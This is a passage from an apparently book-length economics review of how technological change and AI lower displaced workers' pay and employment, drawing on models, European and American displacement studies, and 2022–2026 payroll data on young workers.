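In the models so far, the bookkeeper could always get another bookkeeping job if she waited long enough. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, drop that assumption. They argue that technology changes the skills employers want in new jobs, so some people who did the old job well cannot get the new one. For example, between 2010 and 2017 the share of American job advertisements for advertising and marketing managers that asked for computer or software skills rose by more than 11 percentage points, and employers began to name products such as Salesforce and Google Analytics.

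The simplest version of the model, which Braxton and Taska (2022) set out in their *Online Appendix*, has two periods and two occupations. The low-technology occupation requires a skill level of *z*L and the high-technology one a higher level, *z*H. Each worker has a general skill level *h*. Employers hire anyone who meets the requirement and turn away everyone else. Pay is a fixed share *ω* of the technology level, so the jobs pay *ωz*L and *ωz*H. A worker whom nobody hires gets a benefit *b*, which is less than *ωz*L. The value of searching is then:

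*U*(*h*) = the larger, over the two occupations, of *p*(*h*, *z*) × *ωz* + (1 − *p*(*h*, *z*)) × *b*

Because *p* is 1 for a worker who meets the requirement and 0 for one who does not, the formula reduces to a cutoff. Workers with *h* of at least *z*H apply for the better job, and the rest apply for the worse one.

In the second period, new technology raises the skill requirement in the high-technology occupation from *z*H to *z*H′, but only in new jobs. Existing jobs keep the old technology and requirement, so a worker whose skill lies between the two levels is unaffected while she keeps her job. If she loses it, years of gradual change in her occupation affect her all at once, because she no longer qualifies for the same work elsewhere and takes a low-technology job, where employers can still use her skills.

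Workers above the new cutoff gain from moving, because their next job uses the new technology and pays more. Whether displaced workers lose on average depends on *π*, the share who fall between the old cutoff and the new one. They lose if:

*π* > (*z*H′ − *z*H) ÷ (*z*H′ − *z*L)

Suppose the old job paid $1,000, its updated version pays $1,100 and the low-technology job pays $700. The right-hand side is 100 ÷ 400, so displaced workers lose on average if more than a quarter of them miss the new cutoff. If 40 percent miss it, average pay after displacement is $940, a fall of 6 percent. The workers who miss the cutoff lose 30 percent of their pay, and the others gain 10 percent.

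Braxton and Taska use American survey data to estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. In the dissertation's fuller model, most of the rest comes from the loss of specific skills.

In the model, new technology makes people more productive if they have the skills to use it, and the skill requirement only rises. This fits the clerks the insurer keeps to review an AI system's decisions, if reviewing takes more judgement than processing did. The model fits less well where AI lets newcomers do the work. Employers would then still consider the displaced bookkeeper, but she would face more rivals and lower pay.

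*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models occupations that combine several tasks and workers who have different mixtures of skills, and automating one task changes which skills the rest of the job rewards. The effects on earnings are large and differ widely between workers. In such a model, a bookkeeper who is good with clients might gain when software takes over the ledgers, while a colleague valued for accuracy might lose.

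### When employers become choosier

In Braxton and Taska's model the job changes. In the model that Huckfeldt (2022) proposes in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, the job can stay the same while employers become more selective about whom they hire for it. Some jobs reward skill and others do not:

output in a job that rewards skill = *Z* × *h*

output in a job that does not = *Z*

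*h* is again the worker's skill, and *Z* is the productivity of the whole economy, which falls in a recession. Firms aim each job advertisement at workers of a particular skill level, and they pay more to advertise skilled jobs. They keep posting advertisements until the chance of filling a job, multiplied by the profit it would bring, equals the cost of advertising it.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a firm keeps a fifth of what a worker produces and that hiring one costs $12,000. A worker then has to produce at least $60,000 for the firm to recover that cost. The bookkeeper would produce $63,000 in a normal year, so the firm will hire her. If a recession cuts everyone's output by 10 percent, she would produce $56,700 and the firm stops advertising to people like her, although her skill has not changed.

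An unemployed worker decides which kind of job to look for by comparing two products. She looks for a skilled job if:

*p*H × (*W*H − *U*) ≥ *p*L × (*W*L − *U*)

The left side is her chance of finding a job that rewards skill, multiplied by how much better off it would make her than unemployment. The right side is the same product for a job that does not reward skill. More skilled workers have a higher chance of finding skilled work, so the rule again gives a cutoff, *h*\*, above which workers seek skilled jobs and below which they seek the other kind. When *Z* falls, the cutoff rises, and some workers who would have sought skilled jobs in good times now do better to seek jobs that do not reward skill. They also lose more than the people who usually make this move, because they earned more before and their new jobs pay nothing extra for their skill.

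In the model, workers' skills grow on the job and can fade during unemployment, when they may also suddenly become obsolete. Huckfeldt's example is a machinist who loses her job, finds that her skills don't apply to newer machines, becomes a salesperson and eventually a manager. She can move back up because people in lesser jobs search as effectively as the unemployed do. Nobody in the model has a reason to quit a lesser job to look for a better one.

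Highly skilled workers can have trouble getting even a lesser job. Firms with simple jobs expect them to leave as soon as something better comes up, so the firms advertise less to them. An experienced bookkeeper could be too weak a candidate for the remaining skilled posts and still seem overqualified for shop work.

Huckfeldt finds in American surveys that the cost of job loss falls mainly on people who move to lower-paying occupations, as the model implies. Applying the model to AI takes some care, because the cutoff comes back down after a recession, while a skill that AI has made cheap is unlikely to recover its price. The effect of AI is more like the machinist's knowledge becoming obsolete. A recession and AI can also affect the same workers at once. If firms lay off their bookkeepers during a downturn, the bookkeepers' skills have lost value just as employers are demanding more, and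 some who would have found skilled work in a boom will end up in the shop.

### When the nearest alternatives lose too

Both models include an occupation that the technology does not affect. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) examines how hard it is for workers to move into one. In its model, each worker chooses the occupation with the highest *w* × *ε*, where *w* is the occupation's wage and *ε* is how well suited she is to it. A worker's suitability is similar across similar occupations. A good data analyst would probably make a good financial analyst, but her skill at analysis is little evidence that she would weld well.

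Fan placed 306 American occupations on scales of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, and had ChatGPT judge which of 19,200 work tasks automation or AI could do. Exposure to automation was concentrated in manual occupations, and exposure to AI in cognitive ones. Workers can therefore move most easily to occupations exposed to the same technology, where moving helps them least. For example, an analyst threatened by AI can readily switch to market research, which AI also threatens, while management is less exposed but harder to move into.

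The main equation gives the share of a shock that ends up in pay:

pass-through = *σ* ÷ (*σ* + *λ*)

If nobody could change occupation, the full loss of demand would fall on pay, and pass-through would be 100 percent. Movement between occupations reduces pass-through. *σ* measures how strongly employers respond to an occupation's pay, and *λ* measures how readily workers move away from the occupations that lose demand. *λ* depends on which occupations lose demand at the same time.

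Fan illustrates this with two cognitive occupations, which could be bookkeeping and payroll work, and two manual ones, which could be warehouse work and cleaning. If demand shifts from one cognitive occupation to the other, *λ* equals *θ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*), where *θ* measures how easily people move between different kinds of skill and *ρ* measures how well a skill transfers between occupations that use it. If demand shifts from both cognitive occupations to the manual ones, *λ* is only *θ*. Fan's estimates for the US are 1.1 for *θ* and 0.77 for *ρ* in cognitive work, so *λ* is about 4.8 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. With *σ* at 1.34, pass-through is 22 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second. A shock that would cut bookkeepers' relative pay by 10 percent if nobody moved therefore cuts it by 2.2 percent when demand shifts to payroll work, and by 5.5 percent when demand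 shifts from both occupations to manual work.

Fan finds that the share of a shock that passes into wages ranges from 20 to 50 percent across all 306 occupations. A standard model, which treats every occupation as an equally good substitute for every other, gives 30 percent for each. Changing occupation recovers only about 20 percent of the pay that workers lose to automation, against 30 percent in the standard model. Workers fare worse when change is faster. In a scenario where AI reaches by 2030 the scale that automation took decades to reach, movement between occupations at first absorbs less than a third of the shock.

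These figures are based on how American workers responded to automation between 1980 and 2010, and on ChatGPT's estimates of what AI could do, which may differ from what firms adopt. The main model also fixes the total number of people at work, so a shock can lower pay or move people between occupations but cannot make anyone unemployed. Not every loss in the model counts as underemployment, because some workers stay in their occupation at lower pay. Fan explains why moving to a comparable occupation, the obvious remedy, may recover so little of the loss.

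Workers in the same occupation also differ in how much they would lose by switching to another. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek, 2025) measures this loss using each worker's best alternative. Generalists, who would lose little, were more likely to leave routine work, and their wages later grew as fast as those of similar workers who had started outside it. Specialists mostly stayed, and their wages fell behind. A bookkeeper who has also managed staff and dealt with suppliers is therefore better placed than one who has only kept ledgers, even if they have the same pay and job title.

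### When theory predicts unemployment instead

All three models give displaced workers somewhere to go. Remove that assumption and the same reasoning leads to joblessness.

If pay in lesser jobs cannot fall, an influx of displaced workers can cause unemployment. Suppose a town's shops employ 1,000 assistants at $700 a week and would take on 1 percent more for every 1 percent fall in pay. Fifty displaced bookkeepers then look for work in the shops. The shops can absorb them if pay for all assistants drops by about 5 percent, to $665. If a minimum wage or a union agreement holds pay at $700, fifty people stay out of work, and some of them may be shop assistants whom the bookkeepers beat to a job.

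Benefits close to the pay on offer have a similar effect. If the benefit is $600 instead of $400, the first bookkeeper's break-even search rises from 50 weeks to 75, and if it is $700, she would accept a search of any length within her 100 weeks. Braxton and Taska's cutoff result depends on their assumption that the benefit is lower than the worst wage. If it were higher, workers who missed the new requirement would stay on the benefit and never take the low-technology job. Since benefits usually depend on past earnings, people who stand to lose the most pay are the most likely to be in this position, at least until the benefit runs out.

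Some workers may be unable to get any job. The two-period model assumes that everyone qualifies for the low-technology occupation, but a worker below its cutoff would get no offers, and neither would one who cannot travel to the vacancies. Huckfeldt's model also excludes workers with no available job. It assumes that skilled jobs cost more to advertise than simple ones, which guarantees that firms recruit at every skill level.

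Finally, AI may also affect the fallback occupations. If it cuts pay by a fifth in both bookkeeping and shop work while the benefit stays at $400, wages fall to $800 and $560. The break-even search lengthens from 50 weeks to 60 because the benefit is now closer to both wages. There would also be fewer jobs of either kind.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a market of 300 people and 25 firms in which pay is fixed and AI systems compete with people for every job. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and they dismiss a person when an AI would save them more over twelve periods than the dismissal costs. When AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, unemployment is 4.1 percentage points higher than in otherwise identical runs without AI. The increase is 7.2 points when the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, but only 0.3 points when it is 8.

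In the simulation, AI that costs as much as a person does more damage than cheap AI, raising unemployment by 9.2 points without any dismissals. Cheap AI encourages firms to expand, and people get some of the new jobs. Expensive AI gives firms no reason to expand, but it still fills many vacancies because it applies for jobs constantly while people find openings slowly. Laws against dismissal would not help the workers who miss out on these jobs, because they were never hired.

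In Fofanah's simulation, about 32 percent of people are unemployed after AI arrives, and most of them would be unemployed even without it. These numbers follow from the assumptions, and Fofanah calls the parameters stylised. Nobody in the simulation can offer to work for less, take a part-time job or move to an occupation unaffected by AI, so everyone who loses out to AI becomes unemployed. The simulation can show how AI could displace people through hiring, but not how many of them would be unemployed and how many underemployed.

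*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a paper on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also models a labour market in which workers and firms take time to find each other. The model is fitted to American data and has more than one possible long-run outcome. In one, productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23 percent, with half of that loss in the first five years. In another, AI grows without limit and employment hardly changes.

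## What happened to displaced workers in past technological change

In the models, displaced workers take lesser jobs under some conditions and stay jobless under others. Records of past job losses show how often each happened and what workers lost. Most studies cover job losses from all causes, but a few isolate the role of technology.

### How researchers measure the loss

Suppose a worker earned $50,000 a year before she lost her job and earns $45,000 five years later. She has lost more than $5,000 a year if the old job would have brought pay rises. Nobody can observe what she would have earned, so researchers estimate it from similar workers who kept their jobs. If their pay rose from $50,000 to $56,000 over the same years, then:

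loss = (56,000 − 50,000) − (45,000 − 50,000) = $11,000 a year

The economists Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan applied this comparison to Pennsylvania workers in 1993, and most later studies follow them. Researchers repeat it for each quarter or year, often from five years before the job loss to five years after, using a regression:

*Y* = *c* + *γ* + controls + *δ*(*k*) + error

*Y* is a worker's earnings in a given quarter. *c* covers everything about the worker that stays the same over time, and *γ* covers whatever affected all workers in that quarter. *δ*(*k*) is the earnings gap between displaced workers and the comparison group *k* quarters after the job loss. The method assumes that the two groups' earnings would have moved in parallel if nobody had lost a job. Researchers check that they did so in the years before the job loss.

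Firms often dismiss their weaker workers first, and those workers might have fallen behind even if they had kept their jobs. Researchers therefore mostly study people who had held their jobs for several years and lost them in a mass layoff, in which an employer sheds at least 30 percent of its staff. This makes the estimates more trustworthy but leaves out many technological job losses. These studies would probably not count the claims handler, because an insurer that dismisses eight of its ten claims clerks may keep nearly all its other staff.

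The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. Some researchers compare displaced workers only with people who stayed with the same employer throughout, which selects people whose careers went unusually well. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) found that this rule can double the estimated loss.

### Joblessness, hours and pay

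Expected weekly earnings are the product of three numbers:

expected earnings = chance of having work × weekly hours × hourly pay

Suppose a worker has a secure job that pays $30 an hour for 40 hours, or $1,200 a week. After displacement, she has a 90 percent chance of being in work, at $25 an hour for 36 hours a week. Her expected weekly earnings are then 0.9 × 36 × $25, or $810, a fall of $390.

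Dividing up the $390 in dollars gives an answer that depends on the order of the steps. A 10 percent risk of joblessness costs $120 if we apply it to the old job's $1,200, but only $90 if we first reduce the hours and pay. Logarithms avoid the problem because the log of a product is the sum of the logs:

ln(1,200 ÷ 810) = ln(1 ÷ 0.9) + ln(40 ÷ 36) + ln(30 ÷ 25)

0.393 = 0.105 + 0.105 + 0.182

Joblessness accounts for 27 percent of the fall in earnings, shorter hours for another 27 percent and lower hourly pay for 46 percent. A log point is a difference of 0.01 on a natural log scale, which is close to 1 percent for small changes.

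Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury made this split in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (2018), using Washington State earnings records that include hours. They followed 2,690 people who had spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs around mass layoffs in 2008–2010, and compared them with 13,290 people who stayed with their employers.

| Loss relative to comparison group, in log points | First quarter after job loss | Five years after |
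|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 55 | 16.4 |
| Hours | 42 | 4.7 |
| Hourly pay | 13 | 11.5 |

In the first quarter after workers lost their jobs, reduced hours accounted for about three quarters of their lost earnings. Five years later, reduced hours accounted for 29 percent and lower hourly pay for 70 percent. By then the displaced workers were working only about one hour a week less than the comparison group, but their earnings were still about 15 percent lower. Their hourly pay had dropped immediately and hardly recovered.

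The average loss of one hour a week was spread unevenly. The shortfall was largest at the bottom of the range, around 32 hours a week, and much smaller in the middle, while hours at the top rose slightly. The lost hours therefore came mostly from some people ending up on short weeks, while the typical displaced worker had a nearly full week for lower hourly pay.

These results show little joblessness, partly because Lachowska and colleagues included only people who had some earnings in Washington in every calendar year. This excluded anyone who retired, moved to another state or went a whole year without work. Five years after workers lost their jobs, their chance of working in a given quarter was 2.5 percentage points lower than it would have been otherwise.

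A rule like this can greatly change the answer. Suppose that, as in the example above, ten of 100 workers have no job and the other 90 work 36 hours at $25 an hour. Average earnings fall by 32.5 percent if researchers count everyone. If they leave out the ten people without jobs, average earnings fall by 25 percent, and shorter hours account for 37 percent of that fall and lower hourly pay for 63 percent.

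The total loss also varies between American studies. Among workers who claimed unemployment benefits, earnings were 24 percent lower six years after job loss in Pennsylvania in the 1980s, and 32 percent lower in Connecticut after layoffs around 2000. The Pennsylvania figure comes largely from the collapse of the steel industry, and many of the Connecticut workers had built ships. Washington had no similar collapse of a single industry. In their Washington study, Lachowska and colleagues also compared displaced workers with people who had themselves been through at least one temporary layoff, which probably made the losses look smaller. When they included people who never claimed benefits, the loss after five years was 23 percent.

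### Seven European countries

Bertheau and colleagues applied one method to records from seven countries, mostly covering job losses from the 1990s to the 2010s. They included people aged 50 or under who had at least three years in the job and lost it in a mass layoff. They matched each one to a similar worker who was not displaced but was free to change jobs later. The losses after five years were:

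| Country | Annual earnings | Chance of any work in the year | Daily pay of those in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −12% | −4 points | −4 log points |
| Sweden | −11% | −4 points | −8 log points |
| France | −12% | −6 points | −7 log points |
| Austria | −22% | −9 points | −12 log points |
| Portugal | −24% | −17 points | −5 log points |
| Italy | −28% | −18 points | −7 log points |
| Spain | −33% | −16 points | −17 log points |

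Not all of the countries record hours, so daily pay combines hours and hourly pay. Calculated in logs as before, and assuming nearly all the matched workers were still in work, joblessness accounts for roughly 60 percent of the Italian loss and lower daily pay for about 20 percent. In Denmark each accounts for about a third. The rest presumably comes from people who worked only part of the year, since one day's work was enough to count as employed.

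In Spain, Italy and Portugal, between 15 and 25 percent of workers displaced in 2010 had still not found work five years later. Permanent withdrawal from work explains about three quarters of the fall in employment in these countries, and women were more likely than men to withdraw. Differences in workers' measured characteristics explain little of the gap between northern and southern Europe.

Researchers also disagree about why pay falls. Lachowska and colleagues estimated how generously different employers paid workers of the same quality. They found that 70 percent of displaced workers moved to employers at least as generous as their old one, yet typically earned less there. Moving to less generous employers explained only 17 percent of the fall in hourly pay, while over half came from losing a job that had suited the worker unusually well. Bertheau and colleagues used a similar method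 and attributed between 35 percent of the pay loss (in Spain) and all of it (in Portugal) to less generous employers. A fall in pay after job loss therefore does not by itself show that a worker's skills have lost value, because her old employer may have paid everyone well.

### Moving to another occupation

Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), which uses a supplement to the main US household survey. By January 2026, 1.9 million people who had lost full-time jobs as employees were working again, about 10 percent of them part-time. Of those back in full-time jobs who reported their earnings, 51 percent earned less than before, and more than a quarter earned at least 20 percent less. In the survey two years earlier, 38 percent earned less.

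Huckfeldt used the same supplement for 1984 to 2018 to compare people who returned to their old occupation with people who moved to a different one. All 24,920 people in the sample had lost a full-time job in the previous three years and had found another, so his estimates cover lower pay but not joblessness or part-time work. Between 45 and 67 percent had changed occupation, depending on how finely one divides occupations. A move from bookkeeper to payroll clerk counts as a change on a detailed list but may not on a coarse one.

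Displaced workers who changed occupation lost 2.0 to 2.9 times as much pay as those who did not. With the most detailed list of occupations, workers displaced outside a recession lost about 4 percent of weekly pay if they stayed in their occupation and about 10 percent if they left it. Losing the job in a recession added about 5 percentage points to either loss.

Displaced workers who moved to an occupation with lower average pay lost more than those who stayed in their occupation, while those who moved up lost slightly less. Recessions increased only the downward moves. In a separate survey that followed American families from 1968 to 1997, Huckfeldt found that people who stayed in their occupation recovered within four years, while those who switched were still well behind after ten.

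These results fit the models' account of occupational downgrading, but they do not prove that changing occupation caused all of the extra loss. People who cannot find work in their old field may be weaker candidates or live where few employers need them. Some would have lost a lot even if they had stayed in that field.

### When the old occupation has changed

Braxton and Taska studied how technology contributed to these losses. They used American job advertisements to measure how much the share asking for computer or software skills rose in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, and matched this to the earnings of displaced workers in the household survey. In a summary for the Stone Centre, they write that workers displaced from the occupations where this share rose fastest lost the most earnings, because they left those occupations.

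"Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss" estimates that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. If the average displaced worker loses 10 percent of her earnings, about 4.5 percentage points of that come from technology. The estimate covers the fall in earnings, not the cause of the job loss. A worker might lose her job because the company went bankrupt and only then find that other employers want software skills she never needed. The estimate also relies on comparing occupations, and those that took up software quickly may have been changing in other ways too.

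Ivanov (2024), in *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be*, a preliminary draft, tested a similar idea on German workers who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed. German surveys have asked people about their main task at work since 1973, so he could calculate the share of workers in each occupation who mainly did each of 11 tasks. He measured how far an occupation had changed as:

distance = 1 − (sum of *q* × *q*′) ÷ (√(sum of *q*²) × √(sum of *q*′²))

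Here *q* is the share of workers doing each task in the earlier year and *q*′ is the share in the later year. The distance is 0 if the shares have not changed and 1 if the two years have no tasks in common. If 80 percent of an occupation's workers mainly typed and 20 percent mainly advised customers, and the split later became 50 to 50, the distance would be about 0.14.

Ivanov measured how much the tasks in each worker's occupation had changed between the year the worker entered it and the year before the closure. He compared displaced workers with others whose occupations had changed similarly but who kept their jobs, to separate the effect of the change itself from the effect of facing it after a job loss. Where tasks had changed most, displaced workers lost up to 90 percent more than those whose occupations had hardly changed. Longer unemployment and more frequent changes of occupation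 explained most of the difference. Workers who returned to the same occupation had no consistent additional loss.

Braxton and Taska, like Ivanov, find that workers with outdated skills lose most when they leave their occupation. They put different weight on joblessness because Braxton and Taska's American earnings comparison covers only people who have found new work, while Ivanov's German records also track time out of work.

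### Occupations that shrink slowly

Technology can also shrink an occupation without a mass layoff. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed Swedish workers whose occupations declined after 1985 and compared their outcomes up to 2013 with those of similar workers whose occupations had not declined. They used US government handbooks to identify the declining occupations, mainly occupations in which US employment had fallen by at least a quarter.

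Workers in declining occupations earned 5 percent less over 28 years, a loss of about a year and a half's pay. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they lost about 2 percent, or about seven months' pay. The lowest-paid third of each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent, or between two and three years' pay.

The Swedish losses look small beside those of displaced workers because most of the people in the Swedish study were never dismissed. Employers can shrink an occupation by hiring fewer people and letting others retire. If one worker in ten loses 30 percent and the other nine lose nothing, the average loss is 3 percent. Some people may also have moved early to work they liked less, which the figures would not show.

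Sweden also spends heavily on helping people find new work, which may have reduced the losses. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the US, with less precise estimates. In Sweden, the losses were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008.

### Telephone operators

In the US, telephone operators lost their jobs far more abruptly. They connected calls by hand until the telephone company AT&T and its subsidiaries installed switches that let customers dial directly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied this change between 1920 and 1940. Towns switched at different times for reasons that sometimes had little to do with local jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did so in March 1939.

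The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a town switched to dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross followed the women who already had these jobs by linking their census records across ten years, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace those who had changed their names when they married. They compared operators in towns that switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of the same age and neighbourhood.

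Ten years later, the operators in towns that had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators in particular left the workforce. The loss of skill value therefore led to both joblessness and downgrading in the same group of workers.

Young women who entered the labour market after telephone exchanges were automated were no less likely to have jobs than earlier generations. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as telephone operators, and much of the secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. More also worked in restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages fell, though wage data for the period are limited.

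This is good evidence that a local economy can replace lost jobs even if the displaced workers don't recover. Job replacement depended on demand elsewhere. New jobs made up for less of the loss in towns that relied on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

### Losses among people who keep their jobs

Displacement studies leave out people whose skills lose value but who stay in their jobs. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, measured technological exposure for workers in general by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of what each occupation does. They counted only breakthrough patents, which differed from earlier ones and influenced later ones. For example, a 1906 patent for making sheet glass by machine gives glass blowers a high exposure score.

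One study linked a measure of workers' exposure to new technology to American social security earnings records from the early 1980s onward. A one standard deviation rise in exposure lowered the average worker's earnings by about 2 percent over the next five years. The effect was about the same for people with and without a degree, but larger for older workers. People who earned the most for their occupation and industry lost over 4 percent.

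Job loss explained most of the lost earnings among low earners but only a modest share among high earners, whose remaining losses came from weaker earnings growth. Kogan and colleagues think that top earners had the most to lose from a new technology because they had built up the most skill in the old one. Some of these high earners were neither unemployed nor underemployed, since they did the same job for less than they would have earned otherwise.

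Other workers lose chances to move into better-paid occupations. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 18 million American résumés with local wage data to estimate expected career earnings in a given job. One extra industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered those earnings by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two thirds of the fall, and fewer moves into better-paid occupations accounted for the rest. A study that only follows people after a layoff would not measure this loss.

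### Who loses most

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs tracked more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*). They counted displaced workers as technology-displaced if they had lost jobs in the occupations where technology cut employment most that decade.

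Those workers took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their earnings fell by over 3 percent more when they returned to work. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. The economists attribute most of this to downgrading into jobs that were more routine and required less analysis and less dealing with people.

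Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other technology-displaced workers, because they changed occupation more readily and more often moved up. The finding applies less to new graduates than the Goldman economists suggest, because it covers only people who lost a job, not graduates who were never hired. The younger of the two groups studied also had not reached old age, so evidence on displacement late in a career has to come from the older group, born in the 1950s and 1960s.

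Other researchers agree that age matters but disagree about which workers lose most. Kogan and colleagues found the largest losses among older workers, whereas Petrova and colleagues found them among people with 6 to 20 years' experience, with smaller losses among those with less or more. Robots may eliminate the jobs that workers would have moved up to, which matters little to those already at the top, while a technology that makes old knowledge obsolete does the most harm to people who have the most of that knowledge.

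The findings on pay also conflict. The lowest-paid workers in an occupation lost the most in the Swedish study, but the highest-paid lost the most in the American patent study. The Swedish study covered shrinking occupations, where employers may let their lowest-paid workers go first. Patented technologies can change how people do a job without reducing the number who do it, and the losses then fall on experts whose methods are out of date. The studies also measured losses over different periods, 28 years in Sweden and five in the United States.

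### How much of the cost is joblessness

Estimates of joblessness differ partly because researchers leave out different people. Huckfeldt included only people who had found full-time work, so he could not find any joblessness. The Washington State study by Lachowska and colleagues left out people with long gaps in their earnings. Both that study and the European study by Bertheau and colleagues excluded workers who were older than about 50 when they were laid off, the group most likely to stop working for good after losing a job. The Washington study did so to match earlier research, and the European study to limit the influence of early retirement.

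In January 2026, 18 percent of long-tenured American workers aged 20 or over who had been displaced in the previous three years were unemployed, and 16 percent had left the labour force, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics household survey. These figures overstate the lasting effect of displacement, because some of the workers had lost their jobs only weeks earlier and some would have retired anyway. Among the displaced workers aged 25 to 54, 73 percent were back in work, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

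The relative size of losses from joblessness and lower pay also depends on when they are measured. Joblessness causes most of the loss in the first months everywhere. But if a worker is unemployed for six months and then takes a job at 15 percent less pay, the lower pay will have cost her more than the unemployment after about three and a half years in the new job. The extra month of job search in the Goldman study is less than 1 percent of the following decade, so it cannot explain much of a 5-point gap in earnings growth.

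Outcomes also differ between countries when the method is the same. Bertheau and colleagues used the same rules in every country and found that displacement cut the chance of working five years later by 4 percentage points in Denmark and 18 in Italy. Losing the same skill can therefore lead mainly to lower pay in one country and mainly to joblessness in another. For Americans in mid-career, the better evidence suggests that lower pay is the larger long-run loss. Leaving work altogether accounts for much more of the loss among those who lose a job in their late fifties or sixties.

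## What labour data show about AI since 2022

The studies of past job losses follow people for five years or more. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought generative AI into ordinary offices, in November 2022, so the evidence on AI covers four years at most. That is long enough to see whom employers are hiring and roughly what they pay, but not how careers turn out.

If AI were mainly putting people out of work, layoffs and unemployment would rise in the occupations most exposed to it. If employers were using it to avoid hiring, employment would fall among newcomers while existing staff kept their jobs. If it were mainly moving people into worse jobs, unemployment might not change at all, and researchers would have to look for the damage in pay, hours and occupations. American data measure layoffs well, hiring fairly well and moves into worse jobs poorly.

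### Missed hiring in payroll records

The most detailed records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It groups occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

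They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The youngest workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

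Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and 43 were in the others. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, so total employment at that age had fallen by only 2 percent. The drop in exposed jobs therefore does not mean that a fifth of young office workers are out of work. The least exposed occupations include manual work, cleaning and some health care jobs. The figures could reflect would-be office workers taking lesser jobs, or a fall in office hiring and a separate rise in hospital hiring, with nobody changing plans.

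The gap in young workers' employment between jobs with high and low exposure to AI comes from hiring rather than layoffs. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at every age. Departures of young workers slowed at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure, but a gap in hiring opened after 2022. SIEPR reports that human resource executives likewise notice AI's effects mostly when firms merge roles or avoid filling them.

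Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where it mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps them. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in use that does tasks for people, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Use that helps people had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers in their forties. The most exposed young workers also fell furthest behind in the states where people use Claude most. One would expect these patterns if AI were the cause, but the three economists present them as early indicators, not causal estimates.

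In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers up to age 30, so a few years' experience may protect clerks less than it protects analysts. Young women have also fared worse than young men, because more of them work in the exposed jobs that are shrinking.

The payroll records cannot show where the people who missed out on jobs have gone. The main sample includes only full-time workers, so it leaves out a young woman who would have been a claims clerk but works 25 hours a week in a café. If she works full time on a hotel desk, she may be in the sample, but nothing connects her to the claims job she never got. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added part-time and temporary workers, but they were still counting people, not hours. They also found no meaningful change in the rate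 at which young workers who already had jobs switched between more and less exposed occupations.

### How large the gap is nationally

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in ADP's payroll records and by 2 points in the survey, where the margin of error included zero.

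The two sources agree closely about professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations grew much faster than the others in the survey but slightly slower in the payroll records. The Census Bureau also changed its population estimates for 2024, which affects some of these comparisons. It seems reasonable to believe that offices have cut back on hiring young people, but it does not seem reasonable to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

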